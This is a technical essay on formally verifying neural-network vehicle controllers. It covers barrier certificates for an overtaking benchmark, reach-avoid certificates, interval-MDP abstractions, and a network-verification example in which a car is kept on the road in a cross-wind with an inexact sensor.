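The box for the other vehicle touches the lower edge strip at y = −6, so the car can pass only on the upper side, through a gap 12 units wide. The other vehicle blocks half the road, which is 24 metres wide if the unit is a metre. The box is more than twice as wide as it is long, so it looks more like a closed carriageway than a car. The configuration contains no target set.

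LUCID took 93 minutes and 56 seconds on a 16-core desktop computer to verify the overtaking case, using 1,000 sampled transitions, a horizon of five steps and 70 lattice points per dimension. The two benchmarks with two state variables took less than five minutes each, even with 330 lattice points per dimension. For the overtaking car, Schön and colleagues give η = 0.463 and c ≈ 0. The growth term therefore contributes almost nothing, and the bound is almost exactly 1 − 0.463 = 0.537.

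### What the car can reach in five steps

Neither paper makes the calculations that follow, which use only the published equations, sets and noise levels.

Schön and colleagues use a speed of 1 and a time step of 0.5, so the car travels 2.5 units within the five-step horizon. The box for the other vehicle begins 37 units beyond the front of the initial set, so a car driving straight at it would take 74 steps to reach it. The nearer road edge is 5 units from the closest starting position, twice as far as the car can travel within the horizon.

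Only the noise could move the car across the remaining 2.5 units. The position noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, or about 0.022 over five steps, so it would have to reach about 112 standard deviations. The probability of that is below 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰. The true probability of safety is therefore indistinguishable from 1 for every starting state. The same is true of any other controller, including one that steers at random or aims for the road edge, because the calculation depends on nothing about the controller except that it can't change the speed.

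Casablanca and colleagues describe the speed only as fixed and do not give its value. The configuration they print contains neither a speed nor the equations of motion, because a separate script generated the samples. The agreement between the two bounds suggests a speed of 1. At a speed of about 2.2, the car could reach the lower road edge within five steps if it turned towards the edge as sharply as the model allows. It would need a speed of 14.8 to reach the other vehicle, which is 37 units of travel in 2.5 units of time.

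At that speed, each step would be 7.4 units long and the box for the other vehicle is only 5 units long, so the car could also pass straight through the box without being inside it at the end of any step. For example, at a speed of 18.5, a car that started at x = 2 and drove straight ahead would be at x = 39 after four steps and at x = 48.25 after five. The discrete-time model would count this as safe. A faster car would therefore need a shorter time step, and so more steps to cover the same distance. At a speed of 1, the car cannot jump over the box, although it could still cut across a corner of it by less than half a unit.

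Completing the manoeuvre takes far longer than the five-step horizon the certificate covers. Even from the most favourable starting position, the shortest path around the upper corner of the box and past its far end is about 42.3 units long, or 85 steps. The car is still on open road during the first five.

### The gap between the certified and simulated rates

Casablanca and colleagues compared their certified bounds with Monte Carlo estimates of the probability of safety from selected starting states. The estimates were approximately 95–100% across their benchmarks, with no separate figure for the overtaking car. The simulations do not cover the whole initial set, but the distance argument does for the overtaking car at a speed of 1, and it gives a safety probability of practically 100%. Nearly all of the missing 46 percentage points must therefore come from the certificate, as in the one-dimensional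 example worked by hand earlier.

Schön and colleagues found a similar gap on a nonlinear system with two state variables. Over five steps, a barrier built from 35 waves certified a probability of 36.3%, and one built from 99 waves certified 50.0%. They estimated the true probability at 85–88% by running 10,000 simulations from one starting state. They explain that the certified bound might not reach the true value even with unlimited data and waves, because barrier certificates are inherently conservative. Methods that divide the state space into cells give bounds that converge to the true probability as the cells shrink.

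They attribute part of the gap in that example to how close the initial set is to the unsafe set. This cannot explain the result for the overtaking car, which moves half a unit per step and whose initial set is 5 units from the nearest unsafe state. The barrier's limited flexibility is a more likely cause. It has only a few waves with which to be at least 1 along both edges of the road and low in a small patch between them, and the lattice margins make both requirements stricter.

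### How the settings move the bound

Casablanca and colleagues ran the overtaking benchmark with ten combinations of settings, and the certified bound ranged from 10.19% to 53.66%. The car, the sets and the horizon were the same throughout. Six of the ten runs show the pattern:

| Lengthscales of the estimator (x, y, φ) | Set enlargement | η | c | Time (min:s) | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
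| 0.05, 0.09, 5.08 | 3% | 0.46 | 0.00 | 93:56 | 53.66% |
| 0.11, 0.02, 0.43 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 75:01 | 50.20% |
| 17.70, 0.09, 0.01 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.00 | 103:49 | 42.58% |
| 0.00, 7227, 1.02 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.00 | 111:55 | 38.81% |
| 3.24, 0.07, 0.02 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.00 | 37:30 | 22.63% |
| 12583, 0.00, 0.08 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 59:29 | 10.19% |

The fourth run used 80 lattice points per dimension instead of 70. The runs also differ in the lengthscales that determine the barrier's waves. Three runs, the last two shown and another that certified 22.08%, used a heading lengthscale of 0.05 for the waves. The other seven used 0.53 or 1.00, and six of them certified at least 38%.

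Some of the tuned lengthscales are hard to reconcile with the physical problem. In one run, the lengthscale along the road is 12,583, although the road is only 89 units long. The estimator therefore treats all positions along the road as practically the same and cannot distinguish a car at the start from one about to hit the other vehicle. That run still produced a positive bound, with c printed as 0.00, so the method can evidently return a very small c without having learned where the car is going.

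Choosing the highest bound from several runs is legitimate if each bound has been proved, because the true probability is at least as high as all of them. When each proof holds only with some confidence, the risks can add up. If each of ten certificates had a 5% chance of being invalid because of an unlucky sample, the chance that at least one was invalid could be as high as 50%. Picking the highest bound without allowing for estimation error also favours runs whose estimator wrongly predicts that the barrier will fall. Casablanca and colleagues report that the bound varies little when they change the random seed. This suggests that luck in the sampling has little effect, but an estimator can be wrong in the same direction with every seed.

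### From the sampled estimate to the car

Casablanca and colleagues state that their benchmark results certify safety only with respect to the "empirical distribution", meaning that the growth condition holds for the average next value of the barrier as estimated from the 1,000 samples. The bound applies to the car only if the radius ε covers the error in that estimate with a known confidence and the assumed function space contains the car's true embedding. The 53.7% bound uses ε = 0, which allows for no error.

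Schön and colleagues also computed bounds for positive values of ε. At the largest value, ε = 0.021, the certified bound fell to 5.07%, and even that bound has no stated confidence level. The barrier also had to become much more complex, with its norm growing exponentially as ε increased.

The run with ε = 0.021 shows that the estimate is poor. The tightened condition requires the estimated average of the barrier B to fall each step by at least 0.897 minus the small allowance c (0.897 is 0.021 times the norm limit of 6.1 times the kernel amplitude of 7). A bound of 5.07% means that η + 5c is about 0.949, so B is at most 0.949 at the start. If the estimate were accurate, B would average at most about 0.05 after one step and be negative on average after two. But B is never negative in the modelled region, and at a speed of 1 the car is still inside that region after two steps.

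Over all five steps, the estimated falls in B add up to 4.485, but the true average of B can fall by no more than 0.949, including the allowance for c. The estimate must therefore be too low by at least 0.7 per step on average along the car's route, which is a large error on a scale where 1 marks an unsafe state. Given the limits on the barrier's norm and the kernel, a valid ε would have to be at least 0.0165. Most of the reported range of ε, from 0 to 0.021, is therefore too small, and nobody has shown that 0.021 is large enough.

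The lengthscales are a likely explanation. The 1,000 samples cover an area of 89 by 26 units, about one sample for every 2.3 square units. With lengthscales of 0.054 along the road and 0.094 across it, a sample has almost no influence beyond 0.16 units along the road or 0.28 across it. At least 93% of positions are further than this from every sample. At those positions, the estimated average of B is close to zero whatever the car does, and the growth condition holds automatically because B is never negative.

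This calculation assumes the lengthscales are in the same units as the coordinates, as in the published kernel formula. If the software first rescaled the region to a unit cube, the lengthscales would correspond to about 4.8 and 2.4 units, and neighbouring samples would overlap. The estimate would still be poor, because the argument from the five falls in B doesn't depend on the units.

LUCID can check a barrier against known dynamics by passing it to the dReal solver. Casablanca and colleagues did this for their one-dimensional example. The configuration for the overtaking car includes no equations to check against, although the script that generated the samples must contain them.

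### The horizon at which the bound reaches zero

The bound after T steps is 1 − (η + cT). For the best runs on the two-variable benchmarks, the reported values of η and the bound imply that c is about 0.038 and 0.039, so the bound would reach zero after roughly 22 and 18 steps, respectively.

The overtaking car is different because c is so small. The appendix lists η = 0.46, c = 0.00 and a bound of 53.66%. Allowing for rounding, c is at most about 0.0017, so the bound reaches zero after 322 steps at the earliest. If c were exactly zero, the 53.66% guarantee would hold indefinitely. Schön and colleagues describe c as zero to within the solver's tolerance, which suggests the bound stays above zero for far longer than 322 steps.

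Taken at face value, this certificate therefore covers much more than the benchmark's five steps. Over the 85 steps of a complete overtaking manoeuvre, the formula would still give a bound of at least 40%, even with the largest c that rounding allows. That would be far more interesting than the published result, because a bad controller can hit the other vehicle within 85 steps. But neither paper claims it, and the poor estimate is a good reason not to rely on it. The 85-step bound would depend entirely on the certificate, whereas the distance argument makes the five-step bound true regardless of the certificate's quality.

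One way to test whether the trained network's small c is evidence of good driving is to replace the network with a controller that never steers and sample its transitions in the same way. A car that starts in the middle of the initial set and points straight ahead would then almost certainly hit the other vehicle by about step 80, so any valid certificate for this controller with η = 0.463 would need a c of at least 0.0067. If LUCID again returned a c near zero, the small c for the trained network would not be evidence of good driving. Neither paper reports such a test.

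### Noise, sensors and the other driver

Even over the full manoeuvre, the noise in the benchmark is small compared with the 12-unit gap beside the other vehicle. After 85 steps, the position noise alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 units. The heading noise, if the network did not correct it, would add a sideways drift with a standard deviation of about 0.23 units. Whether the car gets through the gap depends almost entirely on how the network steers, so a method for bounded noise with generous bounds might suit this car better than a probabilistic one.

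The benchmark has no sensor or actuation noise. The Python template on the *Configuration* page of Lucid's documentation has no setting for either. It computes the noise-free next state and then adds Gaussian noise to it. An error in the measured distance to the other vehicle would probably matter more than gusts of this size, since it could delay when the network begins to turn.

The other vehicle is modeled as a box that stays at the same coordinates for the whole drive, so it cannot brake, speed up when it is being overtaken, or move sideways into the gap. The model also has no oncoming traffic, which is often the main danger in overtaking on a two-lane road.

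Earlier research on overtaking included both of these difficulties. In *Safe Autonomous Overtaking with Intention Estimation*, Chipade, Shen and colleagues (2019) consider a two-lane road with an oncoming car and a lead car whose intention is unknown. Their controller estimates that intention, then chooses a path designed to be safe given the estimate. They support it with simulations. In *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2023) also build safety into the controller, by combining barrier conditions with repeated planning several steps ahead. Building safety in differs from certifying a network after training because the designer can choose a controller whose structure makes the proof easier.

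Adding a reacting driver to the LUCID benchmark would require at least one more state variable, such as the other vehicle's speed. Generating the sampled transitions would also require a model of how that driver responds, and the certificate would hold only for drivers who behave as modeled.

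## Proving that the car gets past: target sets

The certificate for the overtaking car does not involve the target set, so it could also hold for a car that never tries to overtake. In the model of Schön and colleagues, a controller that always outputs the largest steering command, π, turns the car 90 degrees at every step. The car drives around a square with sides of half a unit and returns to its starting point every four steps, apart from a little noise. Overtaking takes at least 85 steps, and over that time this car avoids the other vehicle and the road edges with a probability of practically 1.

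### Reach-avoid with and without a deadline

A reach-avoid property adds the missing requirement. Let G be the target set, U the unsafe set, and z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on the states of the car at successive steps. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, define the reach-avoid probability for a deadline of T steps as the probability that

for some t ≤ T, z_t is in G and none of z₀, …, z_t is in U.

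Without a deadline, t can be any number of steps, so a car that takes an hour to get past also succeeds.

The probability also follows from a recursion. Let p_k(z) be the probability of success from state z with k steps left. Then p₀ is 1 in the target set and 0 elsewhere, and

p_{k+1}(z) = 1 in G, 0 in U, and E[p_k(z′)] everywhere else.

The reach-avoid probability can only rise as the deadline gets longer, unlike the probability of safety, which can only fall as the horizon gets longer. In the overtaking benchmark, every controller would have practically no chance of reaching a target beyond the other vehicle within five steps.

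The definition also doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the target. Chen and colleagues give exact figures for a system with one state variable, x′ = (−0.5 + w)x, where w is uniform between −1 and 1. The system starts at −0.9, states with absolute value above 1 are unsafe, and the target set runs from −0.6 to 0.6. Over 50 steps, the reach-avoid probability is 0.7708, but the probability of staying safe is 0.7679. The difference comes from runs that reach the target and later leave the safe region, about three in every thousand.

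### Choosing the target

For a car, much more can go wrong after it reaches the target set. In the overtaking benchmark, the other vehicle occupies x = 40 to 45 and the upper road edge begins at y = 18. Suppose the target set were all of the road between x = 46 and x = 50, with any heading. A car that arrived at y = 17.9 pointing straight at the edge would count as a success, even though it would leave the road one step later.

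Restricting the target to headings along the road and positions well away from the edges would exclude this case. A stronger choice is a target inside an invariant set of whatever controller drives the car afterwards. Once the car reaches this target, it stays safe indefinitely, at least if the noise is bounded. However, this makes the target smaller, which can lower the probability of reaching it but never raise it.

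The target must also be at least half a unit long, because the car advances half a unit per step and could jump over a shorter one without ever counting as having arrived. Reachability tools can prove arrival under bounded noise by showing that the whole enclosure of the reachable set lies inside the target at some step, which requires a longer target. The initial set in the benchmark is 2 units long, so cars that start at its front and rear and drive alike stay 2 units apart. If the target is 1 unit long, both cars could reach it, but they would never be inside it at the same step. A tool would then have to split the initial set into shorter pieces and prove arrival for each piece separately.

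### A strategy for passing a stationary obstacle

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) treats overtaking as a reach-avoid problem. The car must avoid a stationary obstacle and reach a desired region, with no deadline.

Here the neural network models the car's motion, and the method produces the controller. At each step, a strategy picks one of seven actions, each of which switches on a feedback controller that steers the car to a given orientation. For each action, a trained network with four layers of 50 neurons predicts the car's next position and heading, and Gaussian noise is added to the prediction. The region is 10 units long and 2 wide, with headings up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) either way. The car fails if it leaves this region, including by turning past the heading limit.

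The published covariance, taken at face value, implies large noise. A variance of 0.1 in each position coordinate means a standard deviation of about 0.32 per step, so noise would have about an 11% chance of pushing a car from the middle of a one-unit-wide gap out of it in a single step. If 0.1 were the standard deviation instead, that chance would be below one in a million.

The method replaces the continuous state space with a finite model:

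1. It cuts the region into box-shaped cells whose borders line up with the obstacle and the target. One extra state stands for everything outside the region, and the model never leaves that state once it has entered it.
2. For each cell and action, it encloses the points to which the network can send the car before noise. It does this by bounding the network above and below with linear functions over the cell. Because the functions are linear, their values at the cell's corners are enough to determine the enclosure.
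3. It computes the lowest and highest probability that noise carries the car from somewhere in this enclosure into each other cell. The highest comes from the point closest to the centre of the destination cell and the lowest from the point furthest away, so a few evaluations of the normal distribution suffice.

The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite set of states and actions in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The ranges are necessary because each cell contains infinitely many states of the car, and the transition probabilities differ between them.

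The next step is value iteration, which applies the recursion for p_k to the cells until the values converge. To get a lower bound, Adams and colleagues assume that the probabilities take the values within their ranges that are worst for the car, and they choose the strategy's actions to give the best outcome under that assumption. They then keep the strategy fixed and assume the values that are best for the car, which gives an upper bound. For every starting state in the cell, the true probability of success under that strategy lies between the two bounds.

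### An example with three cells

Suppose that the road has only three cells: behind the other vehicle, alongside it, and ahead of it, which is the target. A fourth state stands for failure. The action "pass" has these ranges:

| From | Stay in the same cell | Move to the next cell | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Alongside | 0.10–0.30 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.02–0.10 |

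From the alongside cell, the adversary first makes failure as likely as it can (0.10), then does the same for staying put (0.30), which leaves 0.60 for reaching the target. The worst-case probability of success from there, b, satisfies b = 0.60 + 0.30b, so b is 0.857. From behind, the worst-case probability a satisfies a = 0.20a + 0.70b, so a is 0.75. If the adversary helps instead, the probabilities of success are 0.976 from alongside and 0.964 from behind.

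With a deadline, the lower bound from behind is 0.42 for two steps, 0.63 for three and 0.71 for four, and it approaches 0.75 as the deadline grows.

The bounds of 0.75 and 0.964 do not show whether the car succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95, so some cells have to be split. Adams and colleagues score each cell by multiplying the gap between its two bounds by the total width of the ranges on transitions into it. In the example, the score is 0.021 for the cell behind and 0.041 for the cell alongside, so the method would split the alongside cell. If the chance of failure per step were then at most 0.04 in both halves, and the chance of reaching the target at least 0.74, the lower bound from behind would rise from 0.75 to 0.83. The direction of the cut is based on which side of the cell the linear bounds stretch most.

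### What the overtaking study found

In the overtaking scenario, refinement ended with about 10,000 cells after about 36 minutes on a laptop processor. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed about five times as many. With seven actions, 10,000 cells give some 700 million possible transitions, so it matters that each pair of bounds is quick to compute. The small cells were mainly in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle.

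Adams and colleagues sort the starting states into three groups by their bounds on the probability of success: those with a lower bound of at least 0.95, those with an upper bound below 0.95, and those still undecided. They do not give a probability for any particular state. A state in the second group might still reach 0.95 under a different strategy, because the upper bound applies only to the current one. Some of these states moved to the first group when refinement led to a better strategy.

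The guarantee does not rule out the car hitting the obstacle after reaching the target, because a run counts as successful once its path up to some moment satisfies the requirement. It also assumes that the network is the true model of the car, with no prediction errors beyond the Gaussian noise.

The same method can check a neural controller that is already trained. Adams and colleagues note that their networks can represent a car together with its neural controller. If there is only one such network, only one strategy is possible, and the two bounds become a verification result for that controller.

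### Building the cells from data

An IMDP can also be built from sampled transitions, which removes the need for a trusted model but requires a great many samples. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vehicle with the same three state variables as the overtaking car. The vehicle starts in the lower-left corner of a 10-by-10 area and must reach a 2-by-2 target in the lower-right corner. A wall 7 units high and 1 unit thick stands between the start and the target. The only noise is in the heading.

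They use 125,000 cells and nine actions. The table compares their method, which estimates the transition probabilities separately for each state variable, with an earlier method that estimates them jointly. The figures are lower bounds on the probability of success, certified with 95% confidence.

| Samples per cell and action | Joint estimate | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 26.80% |
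| 5,000 | 56.27% | 75.99% |
| 25,000 | 86.06% | 92.19% |

The last row corresponds to about 28 billion transitions, compared with 1,000 for the overtaking certificate, so this too is a method for simulators. It also requires known Lipschitz constants and noise that affects each state variable independently, but 92.19% is a bound on the probability of completing the task and accounts for sampling error. The controller is a table that assigns an action to each cell, not a neural network.

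*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) does not require the noise distribution to be known, but its guarantees become exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

### Certificates for reaching

A barrier certificate uses no cells, and an equivalent for target sets would be useful. Chen and colleagues explain that this is difficult because proving that the car reaches a target set requires a lower bound on the probability of success, whereas a barrier certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

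Their certificate is a function R of the state together with a number β. In its simplest form, with β at least 0 and a deadline of T steps, it must satisfy

(a) R(z) ≤ 1 − Tβ in the target set;

(b) R(z) ≤ −Tβ in the unsafe set;

(c) R(z) ≤ 0 everywhere else;

(d) E[R(z′)] ≥ R(z) + β for every state outside the target and unsafe sets.

It follows that

probability of reaching the target safely within T steps ≥ R(z₀) + Tβ.

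Induction on k proves that p_k(z), the probability of success with k steps left, is at least R(z) + kβ. For k = 0 this follows from (a), (b) and (c). If the bound holds for k, then for any state z outside the target and unsafe sets, p_{k+1}(z) = E[p_k(z′)] ≥ E[R(z′)] + kβ, which is at least R(z) + (k + 1)β by (d). The bound also holds inside those sets, because p_k is 1 in the target set, where R + kβ is at most 1 by (a), and 0 in the unsafe set, where R + kβ is at most 0 by (b).

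Condition (d) forces the car to make progress, because R has to rise on average at every step until the car arrives or fails. The circling car cannot satisfy it with a useful β, because after four steps the car is back where it started and R has its old value, although it should have risen by 4β.

The certificate can be much weaker than value iteration, as the three-cell example shows. For the worst-case probabilities of "pass" and a deadline of four steps, the best choice is β = 0.158, with R equal to −0.276 behind the other vehicle, 0 alongside, 0.368 ahead and −0.632 after a failure. This certifies only 35.5% from behind, although the exact value is 71.0%. The gap narrows with later deadlines. The certificate gives 65.0% for 20 steps and 70.8% for 50, while the exact value is 75.0% for both.

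Chen and colleagues' general version has a second parameter, α, which lets the required rise depend on the current value of R. They tested it, with polynomials for R, against a method Xue published in 2024. The test used the one-variable system described earlier, for which the exact probability is 0.7708.

| Degree of the polynomial | Xue's method | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1591 | 0.2027 |
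| 6 | 0.3453 | 0.3995 |
| 10 | 0.4606 | 0.4953 |
| 14 | 0.5732 | 0.6080 |

The newer certificate is better at every degree, but even at degree 14 it falls 16 percentage points short, on a system far simpler than a car. The search also requires polynomial dynamics, which rules out the overtaking car. One could try to find R with the sampled estimates and Fourier series that Schön and colleagues use for barriers, since condition (d), like the barrier condition, concerns the average value one step ahead. The error margin would then have to raise the minimum that (d) sets for this average.

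### Streett supermartingales

Schön and colleagues go from safety to more general requirements in a different way, but only in theory. Once they turn to computation, they consider only safety.

For the most general class of requirements, they use the Streett supermartingale, from earlier work by Abate, Giacobbe and others. It is used to prove that a trajectory either visits one set of states, F, only finitely often or visits another set, I, infinitely often. To express overtaking, one could let F be all the states where the car is not past the other vehicle and leave I empty. The proof would then show that the car eventually gets past and stays past.

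The proof needs a function B that is never negative, falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every step in F, and does not rise on average elsewhere. Since B cannot fall below zero, the car cannot remain in F forever. For a car that keeps moving forward, the remaining distance along the road is a natural starting point for B. If I is not empty, B may rise by a limited amount in I.

All of this has to hold inside a region W that the car never leaves, and W must exclude the unsafe set if the proof is to cover collisions. To show that the car stays in W, the method uses another function, V, which must not increase at any next state that can occur. An average is not enough here, and samples cannot show that something never happens. Schön and colleagues therefore assume that the support of the next state is known, meaning a set that contains it with probability 1. (Their data-driven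 theorem prints the condition on V only for states in I, whereas the result it builds on requires it throughout W. The stricter version is the one that keeps the car in W.)

This assumption removes much of what made the sampling approach attractive. Schön and colleagues suggest that it can be met if the noise-free dynamics and the range of the noise are known, and only the noise distribution is unknown. For a neural driving controller, that means having both the network and the equations of the car.

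The paper's overtaking example would still not qualify, because its noise is Gaussian and the next state can therefore be anywhere. V would have to be no higher at any other state than at the current one, so W would have to contain the whole state space, including the positions occupied by the other vehicle. The method can prove that this car overtakes without a collision only if the noise is bounded.

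### Trained neural controllers

Recent research on neural controllers addresses reach-avoid properties in both training and verification. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) is about finding network weights with which the closed loop satisfies a reach-avoid property, instead of checking a network after training. It describes this as still challenging for complicated properties, such as finding a way through many obstacles.

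*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) proposes FaBRe, a verification strategy that uses both overapproximations and underapproximations. Underapproximations are important for backward analysis, which starts from the target set and works out where the car could have come from. To prove that the car arrives, the computed set of starting states must contain only states from which it does arrive, so any error has to make the set too small. For the unsafe set, any error has to make the set too large, because leaving out a single state that leads to a collision would invalidate the proof. In January 2026 the comparison with the leading forward method was still under way. Neither paper's stated results include a proof that a trained network completes an overtaking manoeuvre.

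## Keeping a car on the road in cross-wind with an inexact sensor

The overtaking car's controller receives the exact state, and its certificate covers only five steps. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for a simpler car that allows for sensor noise and has no time limit. A neural network steers this car along a straight road while a changing cross-wind pushes it sideways. If the changes in the wind and the sensor errors stay within stated bounds, the car never leaves the road. The paper also introduces the language it is named after, in which an engineer states what a network must do.

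The example comes from a 1990 article by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore about a conventional controller. Imandra, a company that makes proof software, has published a reconstruction in which all quantities are whole numbers and the controller receives only the signs of the current and previous positions, with no sensor error. Imandra proves that the car never goes more than 3 units from the middle of the road, and that it returns to the middle and stays there once the wind has been constant for four steps. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) also credits the 1990 article with the bound on sensor error, but the bound seems to be a later addition, since the 2022 paper calls its version of the problem modified.

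### The model

Let w be the wind speed, y the car's distance from the middle of the road, v its own sideways velocity and s the latest sensor reading. At each step,

w′ = w + d

y′ = y + v + w′

s′ = y′ + e′

v′ = v + c(s′, s)

where d is the change in the wind, e′ is the error in the new reading, and c is the network, which turns the current and previous readings into a change of velocity. All four variables start at zero. The wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The road is 6 units wide, so the unsafe set is every state with y above 3 or below −3. There is no target set.

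The wind speed is part of the state, so only changes in it count as noise. The proof therefore covers a wind that blows from one side for hours and a sensor that is always off in the same direction.

### The condition on the network

Let p = y + v + w, the car's next position if the wind does not change. If the wind changes by d, the next position is y′ = p + d. Since d is between −1 and 1, y′ is on the road whenever p is between −2 and 2. The network's task is to keep p in that range.

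After the next step, the new value of p is

p′ = y′ + v′ + w′ = y′ + (v + w′) + c(s′, s).

By the second equation of motion, v + w′ equals y′ − y, the distance the car has just moved. So

p′ = 2y′ − y + c(s′, s).

The network does not receive y′ and y, only the readings s′ = y′ + e′ and s = y + e. Substituting these gives

p′ = [c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e.

The two error terms together are at most 0.75 in size, so p′ stays between −2 and 2 if the bracket stays between −1.25 and 1.25. A car on the road produces readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The network must therefore satisfy

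|c(x, z) + 2x − z| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |z| ≤ 3.25,

where x is the current reading and z the previous one. This is the condition that Daggitt and colleagues use. The sum 2x − z estimates where the car would be next if it repeated its last movement, and the network has to cancel this to within 1.25 units.

Suppose that at some step the car is on the road, its reading is off by at most 0.25, and p is between −2 and 2. Then the next position is on the road, so both readings are in the range that the condition covers, and p′ is again between −2 and 2. All of this holds at the start, when every variable is zero, so by induction it holds at every later step. These states therefore form an invariant. Imandra's proof of the original version lists 13 good combinations of y and v + w, and p lies between −2 and 2 in all of them.

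For example, suppose a car is at y = 1 with wind w = 3 and velocity v = −2.2, so p = 1.8. Its sensor reads 1.2, which is 0.2 too high.

1. The wind rises by 1 to 4, and the car moves to 1 − 2.2 + 4 = 2.8, close to the edge.
2. The sensor reads 2.55, which is 0.25 too low. The network has to cancel 2 × 2.55 − 1.2 = 3.9, so the condition allows any output between −5.15 and −2.65.
3. Suppose the network outputs −2.7, almost the weakest correction allowed. The velocity becomes −4.9, and p′ = 2.8 − 4.9 + 4 = 1.9.
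4. Even if the wind rises by 1 again, the car moves only to 2.9 and is still on the road.

### When the sensor is worse than assumed

Now suppose the two sensor errors are 0.35 in size instead, giving readings of 1.35 and 2.45. The network has to cancel 3.55, and an output of −2.35 satisfies the condition. The velocity becomes −4.55 and p′ is 2.25. If the wind rises by 1 again, the car ends up at 3.25, which is off the road, even though the network met the condition.

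By the same derivation, if the sensor can be off by up to E, the readings range up to 3 + E and the tolerance becomes 2 − 3E instead of 1.25.

| Largest sensor error | Range of readings to check | Tolerance for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | ±3.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | ±3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | ±3.6 | 0.2 |

The tolerance falls to zero when the sensor error reaches two thirds of a unit, and beyond that this argument cannot prove any network safe. A network that cancels more precisely than required can make up for a worse sensor, but someone has to rerun the check with the new numbers.

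The worst case occurs only when the sensor errors alternate in sign. A constant offset e contributes only −2e + e = −e, so a sensor that always reads 0.25 too high uses a third of the allowance. A single bad reading affects two steps, because the network uses each reading twice. If the car is still on the road afterwards, the guarantee holds again after two consecutive steps with readings within the bound.

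The model has no actuation noise, but the derivation extends to it easily. If the executed change of velocity differs from the commanded one by at most A, the difference adds directly to p′, and the tolerance falls to 2 − 3E − A. These differences do not build up over time, because the network uses measured positions and so corrects for earlier errors.

### How simple the car is

The car in this model has no heading and slides sideways at whatever velocity the network sets. If the previous reading was −3.25 and the current one is 3.25, the condition requires a change of velocity of at least 8.5 units per step. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial on the example, gives the bounds in metres and metres per second. In those units, the car would have to change its sideways velocity by more than 30 kilometres per hour in an instant. The 2022 paper also sets no limit on the wind speed or the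 car's velocity. The modelled car can therefore steer against any wind that builds up slowly enough, whereas a real car's tyres would eventually lose their grip.

The model also omits other traffic and movement along the road. The car is again a point, so a real road would have to be 6 units wide plus the width of the car. The discrete time steps are less of a problem here than in the overtaking example, because a car that moves in a straight line between two positions on the road never leaves it.

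The task hardly needs a neural network, because the formula c = z − 2x cancels the estimate exactly, and the equations show that it keeps the car within 1.75 units of the middle. The check establishes that a network with more than 20,000 nodes stays within 1.25 of this formula. Daggitt and colleagues say that the problem is "hardly very challenging" for a network and that the network's size is "complete overkill". They suggest adding waypoints or regions to avoid, which would give the controller more inputs and conflicting aims.

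The original example's second theorem, about returning to the middle, has no counterpart for the network. Once the wind is steady, the next position equals p, so the car stays within 2 units of the middle. But a network whose output was always 1 higher than the formula's would satisfy the condition and hold the car about 1 unit off-centre indefinitely. Proving that the car reaches a narrower target set would require a stricter condition.

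### How a verifier checks the network

The condition is an open-loop property, so a tool that has no model of the car or the wind can check it. Daggitt and colleagues used Marabou, an open-source network verifier. Marabou searches for a counterexample, which is a pair of readings in the permitted range for which c(x, z) + 2x − z is too high or too low. If none exists, the condition holds for all of the infinitely many pairs in that range.

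An exhaustive search of this kind is possible because networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear. Each unit has two phases, passing its input through or outputting zero. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a counterexample is a solution to a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming can decide whether such a solution exists.

A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let t = 2x − z and

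c = ReLU(−t) − 0.9 × ReLU(t).

Over the permitted readings, t ranges from −9.75 to 9.75. There are four combinations of phases, but the units have opposite inputs, so they can share a phase only at t = 0. If t is negative, c = −t, so c + t is zero. If t is positive, c + t is 0.1t, which is at most 0.975, so the network passes.

With 0.8 in place of 0.9, the sum reaches 0.2 × 9.75 = 1.95, and the verifier would return x = 3.25 and z = −3.25 as a counterexample. The car would still be safe. By the equations of motion, it never gets more than 2.65 units from the middle with this network, because consecutive readings are never as far apart as those in the counterexample. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a counterexample to it does not prove that the car can crash.

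With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, too many to try one by one. Verifiers avoid most of them by using branch and bound. They first compute limits on each unit's input, which often show that the unit stays in one phase. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, they replace the kinked graph of the ReLU with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This loosened problem is linear and allows everything the real network can do, so if it has no solution, no combination contains a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into two, one for each phase of an undecided unit, and repeats the procedure on both.

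Marabou took about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop to check the condition for the car's network. Daggitt and colleagues chose it over faster tools because the condition relates the output to the inputs. Many faster tools only calculate which outputs a region of inputs can produce. That is useless here because the correct output varies from −9.75 to 9.75 depending on the readings.

The choice of layers also limits which verifiers will work. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried several verifiers on a network with max-pooling and tanh layers, and two did not support it (*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, 2024). Fixing the phase of a ReLU makes it linear, but this does not work for tanh, which is a smooth curve.

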